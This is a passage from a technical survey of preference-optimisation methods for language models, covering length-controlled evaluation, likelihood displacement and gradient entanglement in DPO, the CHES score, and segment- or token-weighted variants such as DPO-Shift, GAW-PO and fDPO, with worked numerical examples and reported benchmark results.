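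GPT-4's ordinary win rate was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked to be detailed, while its length-controlled win rate rose only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Controlling for length also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote, from 0.94 to 0.98. This is good evidence that the correction removes an artefact of the automatic judge, though human voters may also have length biases.

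However, the regression doesn't distinguish padding from useful detail. If a model wins because its longer answers include necessary steps, φ may capture part of that advantage. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues point out that the estimate also requires each model to produce both short and long responses. If a model always writes at length, the regression has to extrapolate to estimate how it would do at the baseline's length. They suggest prompting such models for shorter or longer answers, so that the evaluation can compare real responses.

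## Likelihood displacement: when the preferred response becomes less likely

Preference training can make the preferred response less likely. The margin between the preferred and rejected responses can grow while both lose probability, provided the rejected one loses more. Several groups had noticed this by October 2024, when Razin and colleagues named it likelihood displacement. By their definition, it occurs when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses.

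The lost probability has to go to other responses. If these are about as good as the preferred one, the displacement is benign. A model that becomes less likely to write "The answer is £8" and more likely to write "They cost £8" is no worse at arithmetic. Displacement is catastrophic if the probability goes to much worse responses, such as ones that give the price as £24.

### Why the loss permits it

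With β at 0.1, very different changes in the two responses give the same margin.

| Preferred response's log-ratio | Rejected response's log-ratio | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| +5 | −5 | 1 |
| +15 | +5 | 1 |
| −10 | −20 | 1 |

The loss is 0.313 in every row, so it does not favour the first outcome over the last. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) makes the same point about whole models, which can improve equally on the preference objective while their probabilities shift in very different ways. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the rejected response's log-ratio has no lower limit, so training can keep lowering the loss by making that response less likely, whatever happens to the preferred one.

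*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which GPT-2 Medium trained for 1,000 passes on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF.

| Pass through the data | Preferred log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

A log-probability of −247 is a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁷, so the model would practically never have written that exact response anyway. A further fall does no harm in itself, and its effect depends on which responses become more likely instead.

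### How preferring "No" to "Never" can produce "Yes"

A model summarises the text so far as a list of numbers called the hidden state. It scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the hidden state and that token's output vector. Suppose there are only three tokens, with the invented output vectors in the table below, and we train the model to prefer "No" to "Never".

The softmax's normalising term cancels, so the gradient moves the hidden state in the direction of the output vector for "No" minus the output vector for "Never", which is (0.5, 0.5). A step in that direction changes each token's score by the dot product of its output vector with (0.5, 0.5).

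| Token | Output vector | Change in score per step | Probability at start | After one step | After four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−1, 0.5) | −0.25 | 60% | 53% | 4% |
| Never | (−1.5, 0) | −0.75 | 30% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Yes | (1, 1) | +1.0 | 10% | 31% | 96% |

"No" becomes more likely relative to "Never" at every step, so the loss keeps improving, but the model ends up answering "Yes". The vectors for "No" and "Never" both have a negative first number, which we can think of as their shared negative meaning. This number is more negative for "Never", so subtracting "Never" from "No" leaves a direction that points away from that meaning and towards "Yes". The score for "No" falls because the dot product of "No" with "Never", 1.5, is larger than the dot product of "No" with itself, 1.25.

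This example keeps the output vectors fixed, but real training changes them too. Razin and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the preferred token loses more probability the more its output vector aligns with the rejected token's. The tokens that gain the most probability are those whose vectors align with the difference between the two.

They also looked for the effect in real models. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. After one pass of SFT on the preferred tokens, the researchers ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives averages over ten runs with different prompts.

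| Model | Preferred over rejected | Preferred token's probability, at start and after its largest fall | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 96%, 27% | variants of "Yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 85%, 1% | variants of "No" and "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 99%, 77% | variants of "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 65%, 44% | variants of "No", "yes", "Yeah" |
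| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 99%, 3% | variants of "Yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 98%, 39% | variants of "Sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

Displacement was mostly benign when the preferred and dispreferred tokens were opposites, since "Yes" lost probability to other spellings of itself. It could be catastrophic when the tokens were similar in meaning. Earlier explanations attributed displacement to limited model capacity, the interaction of many examples or tokens, or the SFT stage. None of these is necessary, because the effect appeared with one prompt and one-token responses, and in base models without SFT.

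### The CHES score

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure they call the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. To compute it, add up the model's hidden states before each token of the preferred response, and do the same for the rejected response. Take the dot product of the two sums, then subtract the dot product of the preferred sum with itself:

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

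This has the same form as the comparison of 1.5 with 1.25 for "No". A high score predicts that the preferred response will lose probability. The exact theory gives each pair of positions its own coefficient, but the researchers set them all to one because they were mostly positive in practice.

To test the score, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, took a group of 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. The probability of the preferred responses fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, didn't predict displacement. Neither did a comparison of the two final hidden states.

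The score also depends on length. Over 99% of the dot products between hidden states in Llama 3 8B were positive on this dataset, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often the longer one. In the pens pair, the preferred response is longer, so the score should be low and DPO would probably make that response more likely.

### When training to refuse makes a model comply

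Razin and colleagues then used DPO to train Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Each model generated two responses to every prompt, and a judge model ranked refusals above non-refusals. Both models already refused often, so in over 70% of pairs both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose the preferred one.

Training reduced the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, and the rate fell similarly on held-out prompts. This resembles the "No" and "Never" case, with compliance taking the place of "Yes". Training only on pairs of refusals or only on pairs of non-refusals had the same effect.

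The researchers tried three remedies. Adding an SFT term for the preferred response prevented the fall in refusals. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate more than the SFT term did, and keeping up to 15% worked about as well. Training on human-labelled responses from a varied set of other models also avoided the problem.

The filter may have worked partly because it favoured pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal, which tended to have low scores and showed the model the intended difference. A simpler rule that kept only those pairs might have done nearly as well. Razin and colleagues also note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is frequently harmless in that setting.

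*ACPO* (2026) tracked displacement in models that handle images as well as text, where the preferred response's implied reward rose briefly and then declined. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) analysed a related problem in agents that use search tools and traced it partly to wrong responses that resemble correct ones. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still described displacement as a critical issue for DPO and its variants.

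### Gradient entanglement

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, explain displacement through the gradients of the two responses. Write g⁺ for the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability and g⁻ for that of the rejected response. A small DPO step moves the parameters along g⁺ − g⁻, so the two log-probabilities change by approximately

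Δ log π(y⁺ | x) = C × ( g⁺ · g⁺ − g⁺ · g⁻ )

Δ log π(y⁻ | x) = C × ( g⁺ · g⁻ − g⁻ · g⁻ )

where C is the step size times the shared coefficient. Each change depends on the other response's gradient through the overlap g⁺ · g⁻, and the researchers call this gradient entanglement. The table shows its effect for some invented values, with C = 1.

| g⁺ · g⁺ | g⁻ · g⁻ | Overlap | Change in preferred | Change in rejected |
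|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 2 | +2 | −7 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 |

The margin grows in every row. In the last row, the rejected response also becomes more likely, which would be a serious problem if the aim were to stop a model from writing it. The researchers found that the rejected response often has the larger gradient, which tends to make both responses less likely.

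One analysis of where the overlap comes from compares two responses that differ in one token in the middle. For example, the preferred response might be "Twelve pens cost £8 in all" and the rejected one "Twelve pens cost £6 in all". Updates for the words before the price cancel exactly. At the price, "£8" is pushed up and "£6" is pushed down. The word "in" also gets an upward push after "£8" and a downward push after "£6", and these need not balance.

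If "in" has a probability of 90% after "£8" and 80% after "£6", the upward push on its score is 0.1 and the downward push is 0.2. If the model treats the two contexts almost identically, both pushes act on nearly the same score and add up to about −0.1. The correct price becomes more likely, but the shared words after it become less likely, and if there are many of them, the preferred response as a whole can become less likely. The proof assumes that the shared words are at least as likely after the preferred token as after the rejected one.

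The researchers tested this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short messages. The preferred response became more likely when the responses were just "Positive" and "Negative". It became less likely when the word "sentiment" followed the label, and fell further with the longer ending "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients of the contrasting words opposed each other, while those of identical words were closely aligned. However, the measured overlaps weren't large enough for the formula above to predict a fall. The researchers attribute this to the formula being only an approximation.

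Results on single tokens also appear to conflict. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues prove that the preferred token should become more likely, but Razin and colleagues saw large drops in its probability. The proof assumes that the hidden state is frozen and only the output vectors are trained, which rules out the mechanism in the "Yes" example. Four of the six preferred tokens in Razin and colleagues' table also started at 96% or higher, so they had little room to rise.

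### Supporting the preferred response or penalising the rejected one less

One remedy is to add a term that helps keep the preferred response likely. DPOP, an early method of this type, adds a penalty only when the preferred response becomes less likely than under the reference model. In the gradient formula, such a term gives g⁺ more weight than g⁻. The next table applies different weights to the entangled example in which both responses became less likely.

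| Weight on g⁺ relative to g⁻ | Change in preferred | Change in rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −4 |
| 1.5 | +1 | −1.5 |
| 2 | +3 | +1 |

Giving the supporting term too much weight makes the rejected response more likely as well. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, a weight equal to the ratio of the gradients' lengths, here 3 to 2, never moves either response in the wrong direction. In their tests on summaries of Reddit posts, four methods with some form of supporting term all raised the preferred response's log-probability.

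Keeping up the likelihood of the whole preferred response may not protect its most important tokens. In the extraction tasks of Fodeh and colleagues, where the paired outputs were nearly identical, DPOP scored higher than DPO on the main labelling measure for all six models, but by at most 1.5 points. Four of the six models still did worse with DPOP than after SFT alone. A rise in the likelihood of brackets and field names can offset a fall in the likelihood of the label that decides correctness, so the researchers' own method supports uncertain tokens individually.

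Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, weaken the penalty on the rejected response instead. They multiply its log-ratio by a factor f below 1:

m = β × { log [ π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ] − f × log [ π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ] }

They prove that, over one step, this raises the preferred response's log-probability relative to ordinary DPO whenever the two gradients overlap positively, as they did in 71.4% of the UltraFeedback test pairs. However, the model becomes worse at separating the two responses. In the entangled example, an f of 0.9 halves the preferred response's fall, from −1 to −0.5. In a real run, an f of 1.05 had the opposite effect, and the model soon wrote unreadable text.

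The results suggest that displacement doesn't matter much in general conversation. With f at 0.95, perplexity on held-out preferred responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO, which means a typical token had a probability of about 22% instead of 5%. Yet on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of ten, Llama 3 8B scored 6.44 with this setting and 6.51 with DPO, while Qwen 2 7B scored 6.88 with both. The best constant setting for Llama, 0.9, scored 6.74. No constant setting beat DPO for Qwen, though some schedules that changed f during training did. In a separate comparison, a judge model favoured DPO-Shift when f was close to 1, but its instructions included rewarding similarity to the preferred answer.

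*GAW-PO*, from October 2026, reduces the penalty only on some tokens. A rejected response can contain correct arithmetic, and suppressing it may also suppress the same arithmetic in good responses. For each rejected token, the method takes the dot product of its gradient with the gradient of the preferred response, and with the average gradient of preferred responses across the dataset. It uses the larger value, s, to set the token's weight:

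wₜ = σ( −sₜ / max |s| )

The maximum is over all tokens in the same rejected response. The weights therefore lie between 0.27 and 0.73, and a token whose gradient is unrelated to the preferred ones gets 0.5. The method weakens the penalty on every rejected token, but most of all on tokens whose gradients resemble the preferred ones.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on about 209,000 pairs and averaged its scores on 11 tests of mathematics, reasoning, coding and knowledge. The average was 39.9 after SFT, 41.0 after DPO and 42.0 after GAW-PO. Most of the gain over DPO came from two tests, with scores rising by 4.4 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and by 3.4 on a coding test. GAW-PO did worse than DPO on three tests, including GPQA, a set of hard science questions, where it scored 29.8 to DPO's 33.3.

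The difference was much larger at low values of β. At a β of 0.002, DPO lost almost all of its performance, while GAW-PO reached its best average, 47.8. Random or uniform weights with the same mean did worse, so a weaker penalty alone doesn't explain the improvement. Computing the weights took about 63 hours of GPU time, compared with 40 for a training run, though the researchers could reuse the weights.

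*Marco-o1 v2* (2025) removes the shared beginning of two reasoning paths from the DPO loss to protect that text. This shouldn't change the gradient, because those terms already cancel in ordinary DPO. The harmful overlap comes from text the responses share after they diverge.

### Are reasoning pairs the most exposed?

The obvious way to teach a model reasoning rather than greetings is to train it on pairs of solutions that differ only in a decisive step. The model then can't learn a difference in tone or length instead. But the two solutions in each pair share most of their tokens, which may make such pairs especially prone to displacement.

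*Correct Reasoning Paths Visit Shared Decision Pivots* (2025) views such pairs more favourably, arguing that they concentrate the update on the steps that control correctness. The one-token analysis partly supports this, since the decisive token does become more likely. Whether the response improves then depends on the later tokens. Suppose training raises the probability of the correct step from 50% to 90% and lowers that of each of 20 later tokens from 95% to 90%. The log-probability of the whole solution falls by about 0.5. If those later tokens affect only the wording, the model gets the answer right 90% of the time instead of 50%. If a change to any of them ruins the calculation, its accuracy falls from 18% to 11%.

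The CHES score is close to zero when two solutions have almost the same hidden states, because H⁺ and H⁻ are then nearly equal. A much longer rejected solution can make the score far higher, so near-identical solutions aren't the worst case by this measure. The effect of length is consistent with *ChainPrune* (2026), which uses gradient entanglement to explain why reasoning deteriorated when DPO and SimPO trained models to prefer shorter chains of reasoning.

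The best-known evidence that displacement harms reasoning comes from Eurus, a family of models for mathematics, coding and logic. In *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024) compared DPO with two other preference methods, KTO and NCA, starting each from the same 7-billion-parameter SFT model.

| Training | Implied reward of preferred responses | MATH | LeetCode | Average of 12 tests |
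|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | not applicable | 32.6% | 20.0% | 46.5% |
| DPO | fell below zero | 28.3% | 8.3% | 44.5% |
| KTO | rose | 33.2% | 18.9% | 48.8% |
| NCA | rose | 34.2% | 14.4% | 48.1% |

DPO lowered the score on eight of the 12 tests. The researchers suggest that falling rewards do little harm in conversation, where many answers are acceptable, but matter more in reasoning, where incorrect answers far outnumber correct ones. Probability taken from a correct solution is then more likely to go to a wrong one. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) adds that lost probability can go to whichever response was already most likely. If the model's most likely wrong price for the pens is £24, training on a pair that rejects £6 could make £24 more common.

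The Eurus comparison doesn't establish this explanation. It covers only three methods, which differ in more than their effect on rewards, and LeetCode scores fell under all three, including the two whose rewards rose. It also provides little evidence about near-identical pairs, because Yuan, Cui and colleagues took the correct and incorrect solutions from different models to make them more varied. Displacement in reasoning therefore doesn't require pairs that differ in a single step.

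Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. They studied GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several solutions to a problem, then makes the correct ones more likely and the others less likely. After a single update, the probability of some correct solutions had barely risen or had fallen. The smallest gains came on problems where the wrong solutions were nearly correct or had the right answer in the wrong format.

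In one example, the problem was to count the odd primes below 30. The wrong solution used a sound method but left out 29 at the end and answered 8 instead of 9. Penalising the whole solution also penalised words such as "prime" and "intersection", which the correct solution needed too. This supports the idea that the preferred response is more likely to lose probability when the two solutions are similar.

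However, raising the probability of correct solutions isn't enough to improve accuracy. When Deng and colleagues removed the penalties on wrong solutions, correct ones generally gained much more probability. But in a full training run with a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, the average score on five tests was 39.8%, compared with 41.1% for ordinary GRPO. Removing the penalty only from tokens that most resembled correct reasoning raised the average to 41.9%. Across five training runs with different models or data, this selective method beat GRPO by 0.8 to 2.4 points. So penalties on wrong solutions provide useful information, but it is difficult to avoid also penalizing the correct parts of those solutions.

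### Displacement and uneven learning

Displacement concerns where probability goes, and uneven learnability concerns which difference between the responses a model learns, so either can occur without the other. Model A could have learned the wrong difference even as the preferred response became more likely. A model trained on the pair "£8 in all" and "£6 in all" has no greeting to learn, but it can still become less likely to write the whole preferred response.

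Detecting displacement and finding which parts of a response changed require different measurements. The preferred response's total log-ratio shows displacement, but not whether the greeting or the reasoning has changed. Each segment's contribution, Aₛ⁺ − Aₛ⁻, shows where the difference between the preferred and rejected responses has grown, but it can be positive even if the preferred segment has lost probability.

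A remedy for one problem may leave the other unchanged or make it worse. In the pens pair, an added SFT term would train the model to produce both "Happy to help!" and "four groups of three". If the greeting is easier to learn, the term could prevent displacement but still produce another model like Model A.

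## Giving description and reasoning separate weights

If descriptions are easier to learn than reasoning, one possible remedy is to give the two segments different weights in the preference loss. Fine-grained DPO (fDPO) does this for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Unlike D²PO, which weights tokens by their position, fDPO weights them by their function. *Fine-Grained Preference Optimization Improves Spatial Reasoning in VLMs* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that using a single β for the whole response can make a model overfit the simpler descriptions and learn too little about reasoning.

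### Scoring the two segments

The questions are about the sizes, distances and positions of objects in a picture. In one example, the model estimates the distance between a fireplace and a TV stand. It judges the fireplace to be 1.2 metres wide and the stand 1.4 metres wide, with 0.2 metres between them. It then adds the gap to half of each width and gets 1.5 metres, which is close to the reference answer. A mistake in either the widths or the addition would have made the answer wrong.

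Fixed headings in the responses separate the image description from the numbered reasoning steps. A judge model then scores the segments on scales from 0 to 4.

| Score | Segment | What the judge checks |
|---|---|---|
| Visual consistency | Description | Whether the objects exist and have the stated attributes, and whether the description is complete and relevant |
| Spatial accuracy | Each segment separately | Whether claims about position and size match the image and a depth map, which estimates how far away each part of the scene is |
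| Logical coherence | Reasoning | Whether the facts are consistent, the steps follow, and the conclusion is justified |

A correct spatial claim can lose up to a fifth of its value if the model hedges it with a word such as "roughly", and up to another fifth if the question wasn't about it.

To build the training pairs, the researchers collected eight responses to each question. Two came from a search procedure that combines several models, two from Gemini 1.5 Pro, two from GPT-4o, and two from the model's own SFT version. The highest-scoring response became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one, which produced 400,000 pairs. For another 100,000, the researchers copied a good response and changed only its conclusion, for example from 11 metres to 10 metres.

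### From quality gaps to weights

The quality gap of a segment is its score in the preferred response minus its score in the rejected one. Write G_d for the description's gap and G_r for the reasoning's. The reasoning weight is

w_r = exp(λG_r) / [ exp(λG_d) + exp(λG_r) ]

and the description weight is w_d = 1 − w_r. Each segment s then gets its own β:

βₛ = β × [ 1 + α(2wₛ − 1) ]

The setting λ determines how strongly the weights respond to the gaps, and α limits how far each β can move from the common value. The loss is the usual one with the new βs inside:

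L = −log σ( β_d (A_d⁺ − A_d⁻) + β_r (A_r⁺ − A_r⁻) )

If β = 0.1, α = 0.3 and λ = 0.6, and the gap is 1 for the description and 2 for the reasoning, the reasoning weight is e^1.2 / (e^0.6 + e^1.2), or 0.646. The β for the reasoning becomes 0.1 × (1 + 0.3 × 0.291), about 0.109, and the β for the description becomes about 0.091.

With two segments, the weights depend only on the difference between the gaps, so gaps of 3 and 4 give the same βs as gaps of 1 and 2.

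| Reasoning gap minus description gap | Reasoning weight | β for description | β for reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.354 | 0.109 | 0.091 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.646 | 0.091 | 0.109 |
| 2 | 0.769 | 0.084 | 0.116 |
| 4 | 0.917 | 0.075 | 0.125 |

Both βs stay between 0.07 and 0.13, however large the difference. fDPO favours whichever segment has the larger gap in that pair, and the first row shows that this isn't always the reasoning.

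These weights can't overcome a large difference in learnability. If descriptions would otherwise grow ten times as fast as reasoning, βs of 0.091 and 0.109 reduce that to about 8.4 times as fast. The loss also has a single sigmoid, which the description can saturate. If the description has contributed 30 before multiplication by its β and the reasoning has contributed nothing, the push on the reasoning is 12% of its starting value, compared with 9% under ordinary DPO.

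### Results on spatial questions

SpatialRGPT-Bench, the main test, has 657 qualitative questions, such as which of two objects is taller, and 749 quantitative ones, mostly about distances and sizes. An estimate of distance or size counts as correct if it is within 25% of the true value.

| Model | Training | Qualitative questions | Quantitative questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | SFT | 69.41% | 30.71% |
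| 4 billion parameters | DPO | 79.29% | 56.61% |
| 4 billion parameters | fDPO | 87.37% | 66.76% |
| 8 billion parameters | SFT | 79.75% | 37.12% |
| 8 billion parameters | DPO | 91.48% | 68.22% |
| 8 billion parameters | fDPO | 95.59% | 77.30% |

For the larger model, fDPO improved on DPO by 4.1 and 9.1 percentage points, which the abstract describes as relative gains. It beat DPO in all 12 question categories at both model sizes. The largest gain for the 8-billion-parameter model was on horizontal distance, where accuracy rose from 56.6% to 72.1%. But ordinary DPO had already raised quantitative accuracy by 31 points over SFT, so even if it under-trained the reasoning, it taught the model a great deal that these questions require.

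Shen and colleagues also varied α and λ on this benchmark, and the scores at the chosen setting match those of the smaller model. The next table combines the two sets of runs. Tilt is the percentage by which β rises for the reasoning and falls for the description when the reasoning gap is larger by 1. The last column is a simple average over the five categories of distance and size.

| Setting | Tilt | Average accuracy |
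|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0% | 51.2% |
| α = 0.1, λ = 0.6 | 2.9% | 55.8% |
| α = 0.3, λ = 0.2 | 3.0% | 56.4% |
| α = 0.2, λ = 0.6 | 5.8% | 59.1% |
| α = 0.3, λ = 0.4 | 5.9% | 60.2% |
| α = 0.3, λ = 0.6 | 8.7% | 62.8% |
| α = 0.3, λ = 0.8 | 11.4% | 60.0% |
| α = 0.4, λ = 0.6 | 11.7% | 61.3% |

Settings that reached nearly the same tilt in different ways had averages within 1.3 points of each other. Ordinary DPO also scored close to what the trend predicts for a tilt of zero. One lucky training run could not easily explain this pattern. The researchers attribute the decline at high values of α to too much focus on one segment, but the average drops by only about two points, which could be chance. Choosing the settings on the test benchmark probably inflates fDPO's scores a little, but even its weakest setting beat DPO by almost five points.

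### Can such a small tilt explain the gain?

The effect is still surprisingly large. If accuracy rose in proportion to the push on the reasoning, a 9% stronger push would add less than 3 points to the 31 that DPO gained over SFT on quantitative questions. Adding 9 points would take a push about 29% stronger, which would require close to the maximum tilt in every pair. The actual gaps may differ by more than 1 in many pairs, but probably not by enough to make the push that strong.

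However, a small improvement in the accuracy of each step can produce a much larger one in the final answer. An answer that depends on five correct steps will be right 59% of the time if each step is right 90% of the time, and 66% of the time if each step is right 92% of the time. This could explain how the small tilt produces the large gain, although nobody has measured the accuracy of individual steps in these models.

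The weaker push on descriptions may also matter. Learning to describe a scene in a certain way could interfere with the model's reasoning through the shared parameters. If so, part of the gain would come from removing unhelpful updates, and the 9% figure for reasoning would understate the effect.

### Is the segment with the larger gap harder to learn?

fDPO treats a larger quality gap as a sign that a segment needs more training. But a clear contrast, such as the one between the two methods in the pens pair, may be easier to learn than a subtle one. The slow progress on ambiguous pairs in the DECOPO study also suggests that small gaps are the difficult ones.

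The gaps are also weak evidence of what the model in training finds difficult. Six of the eight candidate responses came from other systems, so a pair may compare GPT-4o with Gemini. A large reasoning gap in such a pair means that one of those models reasoned much better than the other, but the model in training might already be able to solve the problem.

The overfitting claim would be easy to test, because training already computes the log-probability of every token. The researchers could have plotted A_d⁺ − A_d⁻ and A_r⁺ − A_r⁻ separately during ordinary DPO. If the model were overfitting descriptions, the first curve should rise quickly on the training pairs, while the descriptions it writes for new images stop improving or get worse. The experiments measure final answers instead, and the appendices, which cover the scoring rules, the data and further examples, don't directly measure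 learning by segment either.

Some of the training data also make the model less likely to overfit descriptions. In one published pair, both responses begin by identifying a yellow taxi on the right and a blue taxi on the left, in exactly the same words, so the DPO terms for that opening cancel. In the 100,000 pairs with altered conclusions, the whole description is identical, so those pairs train only the conclusion. If fDPO counts the conclusion as part of the reasoning, it also gives these pairs a slightly larger β than ordinary DPO would. In that case, some of its gain may come from extra training in choosing the right number, which is what the benchmark tests.

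A better justification for the weights doesn't depend on difficulty. If two responses have equally good descriptions but one reasons better, the preference label is evidence about the reasoning, and any updates to the description are noise. It therefore makes sense to shift weight to the reasoning. On this view, fDPO works by improving credit assignment.

The weighting uses the scores only partially. The preferred response can have the worse description if its reasoning is good enough to compensate. If it scores 1 point lower on description and 3 points higher on reasoning, the description's β falls to 0.075, so training still pushes the model towards the worse description at three quarters of the usual strength. Reversing the sign for that segment, or leaving it out of the loss, would use the scores more fully.

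More training runs could show which explanation is right. One run would give reasoning the same extra weight in every pair, and another would shuffle the gaps among the pairs. If the fixed weight worked as well as fDPO, that would support the claim that DPO under-trains reasoning. If fDPO worked only with the real gaps, better credit assignment would be the more likely explanation.

### The two effects of β

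*SP²DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) associates larger values of β with stronger updates, while *β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) associates them with more cautious ones. Both descriptions are correct, but they apply to different stages of training.

If D is the preferred response's log-ratio minus the rejected response's, the margin is βD and the shared coefficient is β σ(−βD). As He and colleagues point out, β appears twice in this coefficient, once as a scale and once inside the sigmoid, where it determines how soon the pair saturates.

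| D | β = 0.03 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.017 | 0.073 | 0.286 |
| 0 | 0.015 | 0.050 | 0.150 |
| 10 | 0.013 | 0.027 | 0.014 |
| 20 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.0007 |
| 30 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.00004 |

At the start of training, when D is zero, the pair with a β of 0.3 gets ten times the push of the pair with a β of 0.03. Once D reaches 30, the pair with the higher β gets less than 1% as much push as the other. Changing β is different from multiplying the loss by a weight. A weight of 3 triples the push at every value of D, whereas raising β from 0.1 to 0.3 triples it only when D is zero.

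The ideal model moves less when β is larger. From the formula for π*, the difference between the two log-ratios at the optimum is

D* = [ r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ] / β

If people prefer one response 90% of the time, its reward is about 2.2 higher than the other's. D* is then 73 with a β of 0.03, 22 with a β of 0.1, and 7 with a β of 0.3. A large β makes the model start moving quickly, but towards a smaller D*.

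Segments behave slightly differently because they share a sigmoid. With βs of 0.091 and 0.109, a reasoning token has about 1.19 times the weight of a description token at every stage, and both saturate together. But the effect on the ideal model is the same as before. Suppose each segment had its own reward and its own KL penalty, and the preferred response's reward was 2 higher on each. The ideal difference in log-ratios would be about 18 for the reasoning and 22 for the description, so the segment that fDPO is meant to train harder would change less. The actual loss can't enforce these separate targets, since it depends only on the sum. In practice, fDPO's weights mainly affect the speed of learning, and they are most useful if training stops well before the optimum.

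### Raising β for whole pairs

The rule in *β-DPO* resembles fDPO's but has the opposite rationale. Wu and colleagues set β for each batch of pairs according to the average margin M:

β_batch = β₀ × [ 1 + α(M − M₀) ]

Here β₀ is the usual setting and M₀ is a running average of the margin M. Both methods raise β when a gap is large. *β-DPO* does this to make training more cautious on pairs that are easy to tell apart, while fDPO does it to make the model learn more from the segment with the larger gap. The gap in *β-DPO* is M, which comes from the model in training and reflects what it has already learned, whereas fDPO's gaps come from a judge and stay the same throughout.

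To show that the best β depends on the data, Wu and colleagues trained models on the original HH-RLHF pairs and on a version with weaker rejected responses, written by a small SFT model. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from about 42% to 33% on the original pairs. The same change raised it from 7% to 31% on the pairs with weaker rejected responses. They suggest that a low β causes overfitting on such pairs.

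Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *ξ-DPO*. They point out that a larger β strengthens the push on pairs the model orders wrongly and weakens it on pairs the model already separates well. Their analysis concerns SimPO, but the table above shows the same pattern for DPO. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.3 roughly quadruples the push at a D of −10 and almost removes it at 30. The benefit of a large β would then come from shifting training effort from well-separated pairs to wrongly ordered ones, and it needn't mean that pairs with large gaps are hard to learn. This shift also makes the result hard to predict for a new dataset, which may have a different mix of these pairs.

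*SP²DPO* includes a control that the fDPO study lacks. Three language models rated how much better the preferred response was in each of about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs, and how confident they were. The product of the two ratings set that pair's β between 0.03 and 0.3. For comparison, He and colleagues also assigned βs at random from the same range, and tried a single β for all pairs, at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

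| Training | Qwen 3 4B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.81% | 38.96% | 30.65% |
| Random β for each pair | 6.02% | 39.35% | 32.02% |
| β from rated gap | 6.82% | 41.02% | 34.19% |
| Best single β | 7.45% | 41.08% | 34.80% |

The rated gaps worked better than random values for all three models, so they contain useful information, but a well-chosen single β did slightly better. Some other combinations of judge and instructions beat the best single β by 0.1 points for Qwen and 1.1 for Gemma, though the researchers picked those combinations by their scores on the same test.

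A tenfold range of βs brought little or no improvement over ordinary DPO, while fDPO gained 9 points with a range of less than twofold. The tasks are very different, since one requires generally helpful answers and the other measurable distances. Varying β between parts of a response may also be more useful than varying it between whole pairs. Without a random control and a comparison with several single βs on the spatial questions, we can't tell how much of fDPO's gain depends on putting the weight on the right segment.

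### Weights that change during training

fDPO calculates its weights before training and never changes them. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, argue that fixed weights become outdated, and they update a separate weight for each token as the model learns.

They first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with ordinary DPO on 2,000 pairs and tracked the token log-ratios in 200 held-out examples. At each of 15 checkpoints, they ranked tokens by the size of their implied reward, ignoring its sign. Only 56% of the top tokens early in training were still among the top tokens at the end. That is well above the 20% expected by chance if the top group contains a fifth of all tokens, but selecting the important tokens early would still have missed many of those that changed most later.

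A token ranks high when training has changed its probability a lot, whether or not it matters to the quality of the response. In the pens pair, Model A's largest log-ratios would be in "Happy to help!". The 56% figure is therefore evidence that the probabilities of different tokens change at different times, but it doesn't show whether those of reasoning tokens change later. An analysis by segment could have shown that.

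The derivation of Se-DPO starts from an objective with a separate KL penalty, βₜ, for each token. Its solution is the familiar one, applied to a single position:

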